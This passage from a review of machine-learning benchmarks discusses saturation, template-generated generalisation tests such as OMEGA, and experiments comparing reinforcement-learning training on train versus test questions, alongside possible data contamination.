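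Templates made no significant difference to saturation (p = 0.10), but only 14 of the benchmarks used them and 46 did not. With about half of all benchmarks saturated, groups of that size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the saturated shares differ by at least about 43 percentage points. The study also found no benefit from keeping test questions private, but only four benchmarks did so, which raises the difference needed to about 72 points. The saturated share rose with age, from 43% of benchmarks under two years old to 55% of those over five, but this trend was not significant either.

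A benchmark is saturated when the best models' scores are close together. This does not show whether it tests generalisation, which depends on how the test questions relate to the training data. A random split of template questions can separate systems clearly while testing only familiar patterns. The best systems might also do equally well on zero-shot questions because they have all learned to handle new relations.

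The index doesn't distinguish success from failure. Akhtar and colleagues define saturation as a tie near the highest achievable score, but they use the best model's score in place of that maximum. Three early networks scored between 97% and 99% on CFQ's random split and between 15% and 19% on its hardest splits. If the index were calculated from those three networks instead of the top five models, it would be about 0.7 for the random split and 0.5 for the hardest ones. For GrailQA, the five best validation scores in the two 2026 papers range from 83.8 to 89.5, which gives an index of about 0.3.

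### Templates designed to test generalisation

Templates also have an advantage, which is that researchers can decide exactly how the test differs from the training data. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, used this to study mathematical reasoning. They wrote 40 problem generators for arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry and logic puzzles. A program produces each problem and computes its answer, and the researchers can set the difficulty. They designed three kinds of test:

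| Test | Training problems | Test problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploratory | Count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of an octagon | The same for a 12-sided polygon |
| Compositional | Find the greatest common divisor of two integers; find the roots of a polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials |
| Transformative | Count the five-letter words that three Cs, two As and two Ts can form | Count the n-letter words that n − 1 copies each of three letters can form |

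In the compositional example, the polynomials are x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. Factorising both shows that they share the factor x² + 1. In the transformative example, listing cases works for the training problem but quickly becomes impractical for the test problem. It is easier to count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that would need n copies of one letter, which leaves 3ⁿ − 3.

The researchers first tested four existing models: DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini. Accuracy was near 100% on the easiest problems and fell towards zero on the hardest. Arithmetic mistakes were only part of the cause. On matrix-rank problems, DeepSeek-R1 calculated less and guessed more as difficulty rose. Calculation made up about 65% of its reasoning at the lowest difficulty and under 40% at the highest, and the calculations it did carry out became more accurate. These models date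 from the first half of 2025, and AI has since become far better at mathematics, so the results do not show what current models can do.

Sun and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 problems for each test. Training on the two easiest levels often helped at the next level. On one kind of logic puzzle, accuracy rose by 61 points on problems like the training ones and by 53 points on harder ones. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. For greatest common divisors, accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3% even after training on levels 1 to 4.

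The model rarely combined skills it had learned separately. Training raised its accuracy on rotating polygons, for example, by nearly 70 points, from 13%, but most gains on combined problems were six points or less. The largest was 15 points, and accuracy did not improve on problems that combined common divisors with polynomial roots. On most transformative problems, accuracy stayed near zero. On one transformative set, about the rank of a matrix, training lowered accuracy by 30 points, from 70%, while raising accuracy on ordinary rank problems by 56 points.

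Accuracy on the combined problems may have changed so little because they were too hard for a model of this size. Qwen may also have already learned the skills in pre-training, since nobody controlled what it saw there. Training a second copy of the model on the combined problems would show how much accuracy on them could improve.

### What if a model trains on the test questions?

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, made that kind of comparison for ordinary benchmarks. They trained one copy of a model on the training questions and another on the test questions, then tested both on the test questions. Their measure is the relative difference between the two accuracies:

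gap = (accuracy after training on the test set − accuracy after training on the training set) / accuracy after training on the test set.

A large gap would mean that the test contains something a model can't learn from the training set. With reinforcement learning, the gap was close to zero. The table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the mathematics benchmarks MATH and GSM8K, the DeepScaler collection of mathematics problems, and the healthcare questions in HeadQA.

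| Benchmark | Before training | 10% of training set | Whole training set | Test set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 68.8 | 73.6 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| GSM8K | 88.4 | 88.8 | 91.7 | 91.9 |
| DeepScaler | 35.7 | 42.1 | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| HeadQA | 52.2 | 72.9 | 75.2 | 75.6 |

Chen and colleagues infer that the test questions are too similar to the training questions to measure generalisation, but there is another explanation. Because the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, the model may learn little about any particular question and mainly learn to make better use of what it learned in earlier training. Almost any questions of the right kind could teach it this. On HeadQA, training on a tenth of the questions was enough to get nine tenths of the gain from the full training set.

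The researchers contrast this with supervised training, where the gap was much larger (35% for MATH). The contrast is hard to interpret because supervised training lowered the model's accuracy on MATH, from 68.8% to 42.0% after training on worked solutions and to 64.2% even after training on the test set. On HeadQA, the reported scores after supervised training on the test set are identical to those of the untrained models at both model sizes, which may be a copying error.

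Qwen may also have been trained on some of the test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports strong signs that the Qwen2.5 models' pre-training data included problems from MATH-500, a widely used set of MATH test problems. Those problems would not have been new to either copy of the model. This can't fully explain the small gaps, because Chen and colleagues also found them with Llama 3 8B and on reading, medical and logic questions.

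Models that score about the same on an ordinary test can still differ greatly on other tests. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) compares two ways of training models to evaluate generated expressions. With enough training data, both produced models that were almost perfect on new expressions from the same distribution, and large differences appeared only when the distribution changed.

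Chen and colleagues looked for such hidden differences with tests that depart from the training data in known ways. In one, they trained models on 2,000 closely related problems and tested them on five groups of problems increasingly distant in meaning from the training set. The 7B model gained 7.3 points on the closest group and lost 2.5 on the farthest. A 3B model gained 2.3 and lost 3.8. The steady decline suggests that the benefit of training fades with distance. The evidence that training harms performance on the farthest group is weak, because each group has only 80 problems and the losses amount to two or three of them.

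Another test changed a rule of mathematics and stated the new rule in the problem. For example, one problem put addition and subtraction before multiplication and division, but the 7B model still used the usual order. The model scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on altered ones. Three doctoral students checked 50 altered problems and judged about 95% of them solvable, so faulty problems explain little of the drop. But applying an unfamiliar rule is harder than applying a familiar one, so some errors may not come from reciting the old rule.

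Researchers could adapt this idea to knowledge bases by changing facts in a private copy, so that a model answering from memory would be wrong. Invented facts are easy to produce, unlike a second set of real-world facts. Researchers still could not tell which relations appeared in the model's pre-training data, but they could tell whether the model had used the knowledge base to find the answer.
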